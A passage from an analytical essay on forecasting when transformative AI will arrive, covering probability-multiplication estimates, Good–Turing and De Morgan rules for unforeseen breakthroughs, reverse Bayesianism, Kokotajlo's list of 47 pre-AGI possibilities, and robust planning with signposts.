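The model's time horizon therefore becomes infinite in under four years, whatever its starting value. Changing that value from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds left the most likely date for a superhuman coder at 2026, though the median moved to 2035. The original model kept the 10% fixed, so its published range left out the uncertainty in one of its most important assumptions. The critic also drew six curves that arguably fit the data if one accepts some excuse for ignoring certain points. Their dates for superhuman coding ranged from less than a year away to never.

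Lifland replied that data can't yet settle many important factors, and that forecasters should make their best guess instead of leaving them out. He thought the acceleration was plausible because, for example, it should be easier for an AI to progress from hundred-year tasks to thousand-year tasks than from one-day tasks to ten-day tasks. He agreed to correct several mistakes and paid the critic $500 for finding them. His revised model treats the 10% as uncertain. He still considered it the least bad model available, and said publishing it let others see where the dates came from and challenge them.

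Both have a point. A forecaster who refuses to guess about missing factors implicitly assumes that they have no effect. But a range made from guesses shows how unsure the forecaster is about those particular guesses, and readers can mistake it for a measurement of the uncertainty in the world. The hand adjustment of a year and a half is meant to make up the difference, but nobody else can check whether it is the right amount.

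### Multiplying the ways to fail

Another approach is to list what could go wrong and give each item a probability. Ari Allyn-Feuer and Ted Sanders did this in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is &lt;1% likely*, their 2023 entry for an essay contest. They defined transformative AGI as AI that could do nearly all human work for less than $25 an hour, and divided the path to it into ten steps, five of which were about avoiding a derailment. Each probability assumes that the earlier steps succeeded.

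| Possible derailment | Chance of avoiding it | Why it might happen |
|---|---|---|
| Government regulation | 70% | People fear for their jobs, and governments for their security |
| Delay caused by AI itself | 90% | A very capable AI might warn people to slow down |
| War | 70% | An invasion of Taiwan could stop most production of AI chips |
| Pandemic | 90% | Better biotechnology makes engineered diseases easier to create |
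| Severe depression | 95% | Investment in AI collapses |

If severe depressions happen once every 200 years, there is about a 10% chance of one in twenty years. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders gave such a depression an even chance of delaying AI past 2043, so they put the chance of a delay from this cause at 5%. Their figure for war relies more on judgement. They thought progress towards AGI would itself make war more likely, because a country that was falling behind might attack before it lost its power.

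Multiplying the five figures gives a 38% chance of avoiding every derailment. The other five steps are new algorithms (60%), a way for AI to learn faster than people do (40%), low enough running costs (16%), cheap and capable robots (60%), and a huge increase in the production of chips and power (46%). The chance of all five is 1.1%, and multiplying that by 38% gives the essay's final answer of 0.4%. These five steps lower the estimate far more than the derailments do. Even without wars, pandemics, depressions or deliberate delays, it would be only about 1%.

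Allyn-Feuer and Sanders concede that multiplying ten probabilities is almost bound to give a low number, and they consider whether they have neglected other paths to success. They reply that their steps are general enough to cover many kinds of AI. Their only firm assumption is that the AI will run on semiconductor transistors made in expensive factories.

That commitment shows how an unlisted breakthrough could matter. The 16% for running costs assumes that nothing will replace the transistor and that hardware will become at most about a hundred times more efficient in fifteen years. Suppose there is a 20% chance that some unlisted invention will solve the problem if the expected methods fail. The chance of passing that step rises from 16% to

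1 − 0.84 × 0.8 ≈ 33%

which doubles the final answer to 0.8%. If each of the five technical steps had the same extra chance, independently of the others, the final answer would be 1.7%. If a single invention had a 20% chance of solving all five at once, it would be about 8%. An AI that was good at engineering might come close to doing that, since it could help design the robots and the chips. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders say they allowed for this by making each step conditional on the earlier ones, but it is hard to tell from the outside whether they allowed enough.

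The list of derailments may also be incomplete, but an unlisted one with a 10% chance of happening would only lower the answer from 0.4% to 0.36%. As with the one-in-a-billion catastrophe, when a calculated probability is very low, whatever the calculation left out is much more likely to raise it than lower it.

### Whether surprises cause delay

Being less certain about a date doesn't in itself make it later, although many people respond to unknown unknowns by moving their forecast later, as Lifland did with the Automated Coder. Suppose a forecaster's median for some milestone is six years away, with a 10% chance that it takes less than three years and a 10% chance that it takes more than twelve. The forecaster then decides that this range is too narrow and moves the 10% points from a factor of two either side of the median to a factor of four, which puts them at one and a half years and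 24 years. If the forecast is lognormal, and therefore symmetrical in multiples of the median, the median stays at six years, but the chance of arrival within three years rises from 10% to 26%.

The average does move later, from about 7 years to nearly 11, because surprises can delay the date by decades but can't move it earlier than today. Changes in the pace of progress have the same effect. Kokotajlo wondered whether to model new AI methods as a yearly chance of changing the slope of the trend. If a milestone is eight years away and a discovery doubles the pace after two years, the remaining six years become three, saving three years. If an obstacle halves the pace at that point instead, the six years become twelve, adding six years. Equal chances of the two would therefore make the average later. As a result, people who quote an average and people who quote a median can disagree about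 the effect of the same surprises.

Surprises may not speed up and delay progress equally, though. In building projects and product launches they mostly cause delay, as when engineers find soft ground where they expected rock or a supplier goes bankrupt. Solar panels and computer chips have improved fairly steadily for decades, and unexpected advances seem to have at least made up for unexpected problems.

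Part of the reason may be that a project usually needs every one of its parts, while progress in a technology often needs only one of many attempts to succeed. Suppose each of ten tasks is equally likely to take one year or three, independently of the others. A builder who needs all ten has only a 1 in 1,024 chance of finishing in one year. If the tasks are instead rival ways of making a better solar panel, and any one of them is enough, the chance of having a better panel in one year is 1,023 in 1,024, even though each task is just as uncertain.

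In AI development, a data centre needs land, chips, electrical transformers and a power connection, and a delay to any of them can hold up the rest. Research into training methods is more like the solar industry, since companies can drop the methods that fail and copy the one that works. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is &lt;1% likely* treats AI as a project with ten necessary parts, while the AI Futures Project mostly extends trends, so their forecasts were likely to be very different even before anyone chose the numbers.

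The planning fallacy, the tendency to be too optimistic about how long one's own projects will take, is a separate reason to move dates later, though people often confuse it with unknown unknowns. It is a bias in the forecaster, so the remedy is to add time, whereas ignorance of what will happen is a reason to widen the range in both directions. A forecaster who adds a few years for "unknown unknowns" may be correcting for optimism without any evidence of having been optimistic.

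AI forecasts have erred in both directions. In the 2023 dialogue *AI Timelines*, Kokotajlo, Ajeya Cotra and Ege Erdil gave median estimates of 4, 13 and 40 years until AI could automate 99% of the jobs that people then did entirely remotely. One reader later commented, after only a short period, that AI had advanced substantially faster than in the scenario Erdil thought typical, while Kokotajlo's predictions for 2024 looked somewhat too aggressive. In the Forecasting Research Institute's larger 2022 tournament, participants underestimated AI on all four tests and overestimated carbon removal. If that pattern is general, forecasters should expect more accelerants in AI software and more blockers in technologies that depend on building things, such as fusion.

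### Kinds of breakthrough that have happened only once

Smithson (2019), in *Incompletely Known Sample Spaces*, says there are very few guidelines for forming beliefs when the list of possibilities is incomplete. He draws partly on biology, because biologists often have to estimate how many species they haven't found yet. Their methods can also give a probability that the next breakthrough will be of a new kind.

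Suppose someone has sorted 40 past breakthroughs into kinds, and 10 of them are the only one of their kind. Suppose also that they could have happened in any order, so each was equally likely to come last. The last one was a new kind only if nothing else on the list matches it, and the chance of that is 10 out of 40, or 25%. The next breakthrough should be about as likely to be new. In general,

chance that the next case is of a new kind ≈ n₁ / N

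where N is the number of cases and n₁ is the number of kinds seen exactly once. This is the Good–Turing estimate.

The algebra shows why it works without anyone knowing how many kinds exist. Let pᵢ be the chance that any particular breakthrough is of kind i. The chance that kind i doesn't appear in N cases and then appears in the next one is

pᵢ × (1 − pᵢ)^N

The chance that it appears exactly once in N cases is

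N × pᵢ × (1 − pᵢ)^(N − 1)

The second expression divided by N equals the first without one factor of (1 − pᵢ), which is close to 1 for a rare kind. So, summed over all kinds, including undiscovered ones, the expected number of kinds seen once, divided by N, almost equals the chance that the next case is new. In an abstract on the method, the statistician Bernard Harris uses the complement, 1 − n₁/N, to estimate "sample coverage", the chance that the next case belongs to a kind already seen.

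In *Predicting the Unpredictable*, Zabell (1991) credits Alan Turing with noticing, while codebreaking in the Second World War, that it is informative to count how many kinds have appeared once, twice and so on. Turing's statistical assistant, I. J. Good, published papers on the subject after the war. Statisticians have since used these methods to estimate how many words Shakespeare knew, including those he never wrote down.

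The 25% is a chance per breakthrough, not per year. Turning it into a forecast also requires an estimate of how many breakthroughs to expect, which has to come from something like the historical rate of discontinuities. If four more happen before transformative AI, the chance that at least one is of a new kind is 1 − 0.75⁴, or about 68%. But the 25% estimate gives no information about what the new kind would be or whether it would affect AI.

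The estimate also depends heavily on how one sorts the cases. Sorted by field, the ten large jumps that AI Impacts found include two structures, two forms of transport, two telegraphs, three weapons and one superconductor. Only the superconductor is alone in its category, so the estimate is 1 in 10, or 10%. If the categories are narrow enough to separate a pyramid from a suspension bridge and a gun from a nuclear bomb, only the two telegraphs match, and the estimate is 8 in 10, or 80%. Neither way of sorting is wrong. A forecaster has to choose categories that suit the question, for example by grouping breakthroughs according to which input to AI they would change, and accept that someone else could reasonably choose others.

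The other assumption is that the order of events doesn't matter, which statisticians call exchangeability. This is reasonable for a biologist catching butterflies in one forest over one summer. Breakthroughs are different, because many depend on earlier ones. Nobody could have built a nuclear weapon before the discovery of fission, for example. If AI systems begin to make discoveries that people wouldn't have made, future breakthroughs may also be more varied than past ones, and an estimate based on past cases would then be too low. Some statistical results need even stronger assumptions. *On Estimating the Probability of Discovering a New Species* (Chao, 1981) studies the case in which all species are equally common, which probably isn't true of kinds of breakthrough.

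There is an older rule for the same problem. In 1838 the mathematician Augustus De Morgan suggested adding one extra category for things not yet observed. If t kinds were known at the start and there have since been N observations, the chance that the next one is new is

1 / (N + t + 1)

Zabell explains the rule with an urn that contains one coloured ball for each known kind and one black ball. Someone draws a ball at random and puts it back with another of the same colour. If they draw the black ball, they put it back with a ball of a new colour instead. There is only one black ball, so new colours become rarer as the urn fills.

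With 40 breakthroughs and no kinds known at the start, De Morgan's rule gives 1 in 41, or about 2.4%, which is a tenth of the Good–Turing figure. The rule does not depend on how many kinds have appeared only once, so it gives the same answer for 40 similar inventions as for 40 completely different ones.

Zabell describes a more general version in which the black ball has a weight θ, making it more or less likely to be drawn than the others. If no kinds are known at the start, the chance of a new one is θ / (N + θ), and the expected number of kinds seen exactly once is θN / (N + θ − 1). With θ equal to 1, 40 cases should include only one such kind, but the illustrative list has ten. A weight of 13 fits that list and gives a 13 in 53 chance that the next breakthrough is of a new kind, or about 25%, which agrees with the other method.

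Zabell's main result justifies rules of this form. One can't assign probabilities to species nobody has imagined, but one can have opinions about the pattern in which new and old species will turn up, without naming any of them. If only the pattern matters and not the order, De Morgan's rule follows from a natural mathematical way of representing ignorance. That makes the rule much less arbitrary than it looks. However, the result doesn't provide a value for θ, and anyone who estimates θ from past breakthroughs has to sort them into kinds first.

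### Possibilities without a description

Counting kinds can give a probability for "something new", but a forecaster also has to decide what to do with that probability. Bayesianism, the standard theory of rational belief, explains how to revise a probability when new evidence arrives, but it is less clear how it applies when someone thinks of a possibility for the first time. Zabell points out that this differs from seeing an event one had judged impossible, because a person who had never considered the event had no opinion to revise.

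The economists Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø proposed a rule for this situation called reverse Bayesianism. When people become aware of a new possibility, they should take probability away from the old ones in proportion, so that the old ones keep the same ratios to each other. If E and F are two of the old possibilities, then

new P(E) / new P(F) = old P(E) / old P(F)

Suppose a forecaster gives a 60% chance that AI progress will continue at its present pace and a 40% chance that it will stall for lack of chips. The forecaster then hears of a third possibility, a war that destroys the chip factories, and gives it 10%. Under the rule, the first two fall to 54% and 36%, so continued progress is still one and a half times as likely as a stall for lack of chips.

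Steele and Stefánsson, in *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness*, ask whether this kind of caution, which makes sense for ordinary learning, can be extended to new ideas. The rule seems reasonable when the new possibility has no particular connection to the old ones, but it works badly when it does. Suppose the forecaster instead learns of a new way to make chips, and thinks there is a 10% chance that it will prevent a stall. All of that 10% should come from the 40% previously given to a stall, since the discovery wouldn't matter if progress was going to continue anyway. The probabilities become 60% for continued progress without the new method, 30% for a stall and 10% for progress that the method rescues. Continued progress without the method was one and a half times as likely as a stall, and is now twice as likely. Most breakthroughs that matter to AI would have a connection like this,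 because they matter by removing or creating an obstacle.

Reverse Bayesianism also applies only after the new idea has arrived, but a forecaster would like to prepare for it beforehand. Steele and Stefánsson (2021), in *Beyond Uncertainty*, describe this as a puzzle. People can't choose what they are aware of, so a new idea always takes them by surprise, yet they seem to learn when such surprises are likely. An experienced traveller in an unfamiliar country, for example, expects problems without knowing what they will be.

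A forecaster can represent that knowledge with a catch-all, a possibility that stands for everything they haven't thought of. If the catch-all gets 10%, the named possibilities add up to 90%. The forecaster's record can suggest how large to make it. If three of their last twenty forecasts failed because of something that wasn't on the list, 15% would be a reasonable start. This is close to the Good–Turing method and has the same weakness, since the future may not resemble the past.

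Revising the catch-all probability for unlisted breakthroughs is harder than choosing its starting value. To update a probability on new evidence, a forecaster has to know how likely that evidence would be if the possibility were true. Suppose AI improves smoothly for another three years. This is what a forecaster would expect if current trends continue, but nobody can say how likely it is if "something I haven't thought of" is on the way. Naming a new possibility causes a similar problem. If a forecaster with a 10% catch-all thinks of a new technology and gives it 4%, perhaps 6% should remain for everything still unlisted. But having missed such a large possibility is also evidence that the list was less complete than it seemed, which is a reason to make the catch-all larger.

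Some philosophers think these problems make catch-alls useless and that Bayesianism therefore needs changing. In *The Nature of Awareness Growth*, de Canson disagrees, arguing that becoming aware of something new means learning to make finer distinctions between possibilities, which ordinary Bayesianism can handle. Atomic power fits this view well, because a forecaster who had given some probability to "a new source of energy" could later have divided it between fission and other sources. X-rays fit it less well, because although someone before 1895 might have given a probability to "a new way to examine patients", the category would have been too broad for that number to be much use in planning a hospital.

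The economist G. L. S. Shackle thought there was no way to know what probability to give a catch-all, and proposed measuring uncertainty by how surprised one would be by each outcome. These degrees of surprise don't have to add up to a fixed total, so a new possibility can join the list without changing the ratings of the others. But they can't be used to weight an average, so a forecaster who would be only mildly surprised by both cheap fusion and a war over Taiwan still can't calculate how far to move the date of transformative AI.

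Even with an agreed probability, a catch-all has no clear value. People who compare plans usually multiply the value of each outcome by its probability and add up the results. Suppose a plan is worth 100 in the outcomes someone has thought of, and the catch-all has a probability of 5%. The known outcomes contribute 95. An unforeseen breakthrough might be a cure for most diseases or a weapon that anyone could build, so it isn't unreasonable to value the unknown outcome anywhere from −1,000 to 1,000. It then contributes between −50 and 50, and the plan is worth between 45 and 145.

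## Lists, scenarios and plans that do not depend on one forecast

Naming more of the things a catch-all stands for makes it smaller and easier to handle. Kokotajlo tried this in June 2020 with *Relevant pre-AGI possibilities*, a list of 47 things that could happen before advanced AI and affect AI safety or policy.

### A list of 47 possibilities

He collected ideas by brainstorming, asking people, searching the web and reading existing lists, including Ray Kurzweil's predictions and the projects of DARPA, the American military's research agency. He then removed those that seemed too implausible or unimportant, though he kept doubtful cases and spent little time on any of them. He sorted the rest into six loose categories.

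| Category | Entries | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs to AI | 8 | Better computing hardware, cheap energy |
| Technical tools | 7 | Prediction tools, persuasion tools |
| Human effectiveness | 8 | Drugs that improve thinking, new kinds of addiction |
| Attitudes toward AGI | 5 | Changes in public attention or investment |
| Precursors to AGI | 8 | Brain scanning, AGI that is too expensive for most uses |
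| Shifts in the balance of power | 11 | Better espionage, a large war, a world government |

Labels on each entry show what it might affect. The main labels are timelines, technical safety (how hard it is to make AI safe), policy (how easily people can coordinate to reduce the risks) and chaos (how chaotic the world is). Chaos matters partly because it favours flexible plans over those that depend on specific predictions.

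The timelines label appears on 31 entries and the policy label on 40. So by Kokotajlo's labels, about a third of the possibilities would matter without changing when advanced AI arrives. Persuasion tools are one example, since a government could use them to control its population regardless of when that happens.

Cheap energy comes under "massive resource glut", which means a steep fall in the real price of an important resource. Possible sources include fusion, solar power, helium-3 from the Moon and methane from the seabed. Kokotajlo's example of a fast fall is aluminium, which went from $12 a pound in 1880 to 78 cents in 1893. He gives the entry all four main labels, but doubts that cheap energy would directly make computing much cheaper. He thought, based on an unofficial analysis of data-centre costs, that energy, raw materials and unskilled labour together made up less than half the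 cost. Electricity is only about 7% of the cost in Epoch AI's recent figures, which is consistent with his view. He thought the indirect effects could be larger, because a richer society might spend more on AI, and energy would become a bigger part of the cost if chips stopped getting more efficient.

### Drawing a future at random

With Asya Bergal, Kokotajlo also made a button that turns the list into imaginary futures. In the simplest version, the user gives each entry a probability of happening before advanced AI, and the button draws a random set of entries. The longer version works in five-year steps:

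1. Give each entry a probability of happening in the next five years in a way that matters strategically.
2. Press the button, and treat the entries it draws as what happens in those years.
3. Revise the probabilities for the following five years in light of those events.
4. Draw again, and repeat as often as needed. Kokotajlo used random numbers to decide whether AGI arrived in each year.

He preferred this to inventing a scenario because people usually choose a feature first, such as slow progress in AI, and then add details that fit. They work backward from an outcome to a past that would justify it, whereas real outcomes follow from earlier events. He also doubted that people can imagine random events as often as their own probabilities imply. Someone who gives each of ten unrelated events a 10% chance should expect at least one of them about 65% of the time, but might leave all ten out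 of a story because each is unlikely.

The draws can also show that the probabilities are wrong. Kokotajlo once decided that his were too high because the futures looked too crazy. Even if each of the 47 entries had only a 5% chance and all were independent, there would be a 91% chance of at least one happening. That means less if many of the entries hardly matter. When a reader asked why the world should be very different by the time AGI arrives, Kokotajlo replied that his bar for strategic relevance was "somewhat low".

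When he used the five-year method himself, AGI arrived in 2029 in his scenario. The first draw included the automation of human labour, and in the story he wrote around it, about ten million Americans had lost driving jobs by 2025. Those losses didn't happen, but he based the story on one random draw and never offered it as a forecast.

The generator's main flaw is that it ignores correlations. Suppose a large war and the destruction of a major chip factory each have a 10% chance. The button would draw both in 1% of futures, but if half of such wars destroyed a factory, both would happen in 5%. It can also draw contradictory entries, such as rapid progress and stagnation in computing hardware. Kokotajlo tells users to redo any future that seems silly, or to flip a coin between entries that conflict. The five-year version reduces the problem because, after a war comes up, the user can raise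 the chance of losing a factory in the next round, but the button still draws entries within each round independently.

### The list in 2026

The table shows what has happened with ten items, more than six years later. Code completion and vulnerability detection are parts of larger entries.

| Item | Has it happened? | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| AI that understands ordinary language | Yes | Language models drafted most of the 2026 review by Sarma and colleagues |
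| Automatic code completion | Yes, and more | Sarma and colleagues quote OpenAI calling a February 2026 coding model "instrumental in creating itself" |
| Theorem provers | Yes | OpenAI checked its September 2026 Navier–Stokes proof with Lean |
| Persuasion tools | Partly | The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says AI text can change beliefs as effectively as human text in experiments |
| Automated vulnerability detection | Yes | The same report describes a competition in which AI found 77% of the flaws in real software |
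| More attention to AGI | Yes | Sarma and colleagues describe AGI's timing as an active policy concern |
| More investment in AGI | Yes | Sarma and colleagues call investment in AI infrastructure unprecedented |
| Concentrated chip manufacturing | Yes | TSMC's chief executive said in January 2026 that cloud companies saw its silicon as their bottleneck |
| Cheap energy | No | The Spokesman-Review reported in April 2026 that no fusion device had made more electricity than it used |
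| Brain-machine interfaces that speed up research | No | Neuralink had 21 people in its trials by January 2026, and most were paralyzed |

Choosing which items to check involves judgement, so the number of successes is not a score for the whole list. Someone who chose world government, nanofactories, global economic collapse and lab-grown brains that do useful work would find no successes. Some items were also easy to predict, since chip manufacturing was already concentrated in 2020 and GPT-3 had come out a few weeks before the list. Kokotajlo supplied probabilities with the button, but he spent only a few seconds on each and asked people not to take them seriously, so they are not a fair test of whether he was overconfident.

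Some of the successes are also incomplete. Vulnerability detection was on the list because it might help spies more than their targets, but defenders can use the same tools to find and fix flaws first. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, it is uncertain which side will benefit more. The entry on persuasion describes tools that work even on people who reason well and have good evidence, and an AI that writes as persuasively as a person is some way short of that.

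A development can also attract wide public attention before the facts are known. In January 2026 this happened with Moltbook, a social network with more than a million AI agents. Security researchers later found that people had been directing much of the activity, according to Sarma and colleagues.

The list treats language tools, persuasion tools and theorem provers as separate possibilities, but general-purpose language models helped bring about all three, along with code completion and much of the progress in vulnerability detection. If each of the five had a 30% chance, the generator would draw all of them together in only about one of every 400 futures, because it draws each one independently. A single advance made them happen within a few years of each other, so this flaw mattered in practice.

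An important omission was progress in algorithms, which a reader pointed out and expected to make training many times more efficient. Kokotajlo replied that he had considered including new insights that speed up AI, but left them out because they seemed too closely tied to timelines. He agreed to add them. Reasoning models, which later changed many forecasts, belong in that category. Algorithmic progress was not an unknown unknown here, because Kokotajlo had already considered it.

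The list also has no entry for a shortage of electricity or for data centres in orbit. It pairs better espionage with better counterespionage, and spare computing hardware with a lack of it, but has no counterpart to the resource glut. A user of the button in 2020 could have drawn a future with fusion power, but not one in which companies waited years for electrical transformers.

### Scenarios in place of a single date

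Since any list will miss something, Sarma and colleagues recommend using forecasts to build scenarios. Military planners decide how they would respond to a war over Taiwan without first agreeing on its probability. They choose scenarios that are plausible, would have serious consequences and need preparation. The RAND team suggests doing the same with AI, including scenarios in which AGI arrives very soon, and paying most attention to those nobody has prepared for.

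A scenario can also connect a forecast to a decision. An official who knows that an event has a 20% chance of happening still doesn't know whether a new policy would raise or lower that chance. The review therefore recommends conditional forecasts, such as how AI progress would change under a different level of investment. Similarly, a foundation worried about breakthroughs could ask what it would do if the price of compute fell by 90% in a year, without having to know whether optical chips, superconducting chips or something else had caused the fall.

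Scenario planners still choose what to include. Sarma and colleagues, for example, mention a long stagnation in AI but don't develop it in detail. They suggest that simulations and science fiction can help people think about breaks from a trend, since novelists described cyberspace and ubiquitous social media before they existed. But in hindsight, the stories that came true are easier to find than the far larger number that didn't.

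People can also mistake a detailed scenario for a prediction. Forethought's *Broad Timelines* expects this to happen with *AI 2027*, a scenario about an early arrival of superhuman AI. Kokotajlo and others meant it as an illustration, but many news outlets reported it as a precise prediction, so readers may dismiss the whole subject if the events it describes don't happen in 2027.

### A plan that works in several futures

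Robust decision making is a method for choosing a plan that gives acceptable results in many futures, even if another plan would do better in the most likely one. Robert Lempert and colleagues at RAND developed it in the early 2000s. Planners test a proposed plan against many possible futures, usually with a computer model, and look for the conditions in which it fails. They then change the plan to deal with those conditions and test it again.

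Suppose a foundation wants to make advanced AI safer and can afford one of two plans. It could spend everything on a research institute that studies AI systems built on today's chips and needs ten years to produce results, or it could spend half on two-year projects and hold the rest in reserve. The median forecast for transformative AI is 2038. The invented numbers below show how much good each plan would do.

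| Plan | AI in 2029 | AI in 2038, on familiar hardware | AI in 2045, on an unexpected kind of computer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Institute | 0 | 100 | 10 |
| Projects and reserve | 50 | 70 | 60 |

The institute is the better choice if the foundation plans only for 2038. But if the foundation considers any result below 40 unacceptable, only the second plan is acceptable in all three futures. The foundation could also compare the plans by regret, which is how far a plan falls short of the best available plan in the same future. The institute's largest regret is 50, while the second plan's is 30.

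Those 30 points are the cost of robustness if the median forecast is right. Whether it is worth paying depends on how likely that future is. If p is the chance of the 2038 future and the other two are equally likely, the institute has the higher average only when

100p + 5(1 − p) > 70p + 55(1 − p)

which means that p has to be above 62.5%. Few forecasters are that sure of any narrow range of dates. Forethought divides one of Kokotajlo's recent forecasts into American presidential terms, and even the most likely term has only a 35% chance. With p at 35%, the institute averages 38 and the second plan averages 60.

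The example also shows why planners can't ignore probabilities altogether. If the 2029 and 2045 futures had a 1% chance each, it would be foolish to give up 30 points to guard against them. The second plan is also robust only across the futures in the table, and nobody can fill in a column for the catch-all. A reserve has some advantage there, since the foundation could spend it on something nobody has yet imagined. But the money would help only if the foundation noticed the change in time and found good uses for it.

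### Signposts

A signpost is an observation that planners agree in advance will make them revise a plan. Deciding beforehand makes it harder to explain away awkward evidence. According to Sarma and colleagues, planners who expect a late arrival would have to reconsider if AI systems could complete software projects lasting several weeks on their own, or if AI largely automated more than half of AI research.

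AI's present weaknesses can suggest other signposts. For example, language models have difficulty learning from experience, as *What Indicators Should We Watch to Disambiguate AGI Timelines?* also mentions. Someone who expects this to delay AGI could watch for a model that keeps improving over its first few months in a job.

The right signpost also depends on the decision. Sarma and colleagues think security measures should respond to what AI can do in the laboratory, because a dangerous ability can matter before anyone sells it. They think changes to education and job training can wait until AI affects employment. They also warn that a yearly review may be too slow. The first *International AI Safety Report*, published in January 2025, needed two updates before the end of that year.

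Planners can watch the inputs through which a breakthrough would act, as well as signposts for named events, which miss any breakthrough that nobody has listed. A sudden fall in the price of compute or electricity would show that something important had happened, even if nobody had predicted the cause. Sarma and colleagues similarly recommend monitoring that can detect discontinuities as well as extend trends. Such monitoring would work less well for a secret weapon or for a training method that a company kept to itself.

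Watching many indicators also produces false alarms. If ten independent indicators each have a 5% chance of a false alarm in a given year, there is a 40% chance of at least one. It would therefore make sense for planners to review a plan when a single indicator is triggered, but to require stronger evidence before abandoning it.

### How much to prepare for an early arrival

Forethought argues that people should give weight to a wide range of dates because experts still disagree so much. *Broad Timelines* gives transformative AI a median date of 2038, with an 80% range from three to a hundred years away. Officials might respond to such a range by choosing the date they like best, which the essay compares to a mayor ignoring a 20% chance that a volcano will erupt next year. They might also wait for the uncertainty to go away, which probably won't happen until it is too late for a careful response.

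Forethought wants governments and academics to prepare more for an early arrival, but suspects that people who already work on AI safety may be preparing too little for a late one. By 2035, for example, American export controls could have given China 13 years to build its own chip industry, and companies other than today's leaders might be ahead in AI. Plans that depend on today's companies, politicians and technology would then be less useful.

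A longer wait would also give slow projects, such as training students or founding a research field, time to produce results. The essay's example is a book, which takes about five years to have a real effect. If there is a 1 in 5 chance that transformative AI arrives first, the book keeps 80% of its expected value. It is still the better choice if it would do more than 1.25 times (1/0.8) as much good as a project with immediate results. *Views on when AGI comes and on strategy to reduce* calls for some people to do work that would help if AGI came in 20 or 50 years.

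Someone can accept the wide range and still give priority to near-term work. If AI arrives soon, there is less time to prepare and fewer people are working on the problem, so each person may achieve more. Near-term plans are also easier to design well because less will have changed. Much of this work would still be useful if AI came later, whereas long-term projects may be worth very little if it comes early. Forethought agrees that AI safety is more neglected now than it will be later, and that this can outweigh the risk of finishing too late.

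The disagreement depends largely on two numbers. Suppose there is a 20% chance of an early arrival, and work aimed at it does three times as much good, if AI does come early, as work aimed at a late arrival does if AI comes late. The early futures then account for

(0.2 × 3) / (0.2 × 3 + 0.8 × 1) ≈ 43%

of the total value at stake. With a 50% chance of an early arrival, the share rises to 75%, and the book would have to do twice as much good as the immediate project to be worth writing. Even then, it wouldn't follow that everyone should work on early futures, because the most useful near-term projects would eventually have enough people.

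The choice also affects how much attention planners should give to unforeseen breakthroughs. If they prepare only for 2029, they can mostly ignore new sources of energy, which would have too little time to spread. Planners who also prepare for 2045 have to allow for technologies that don't exist yet, and have more reason to keep some money in reserve.
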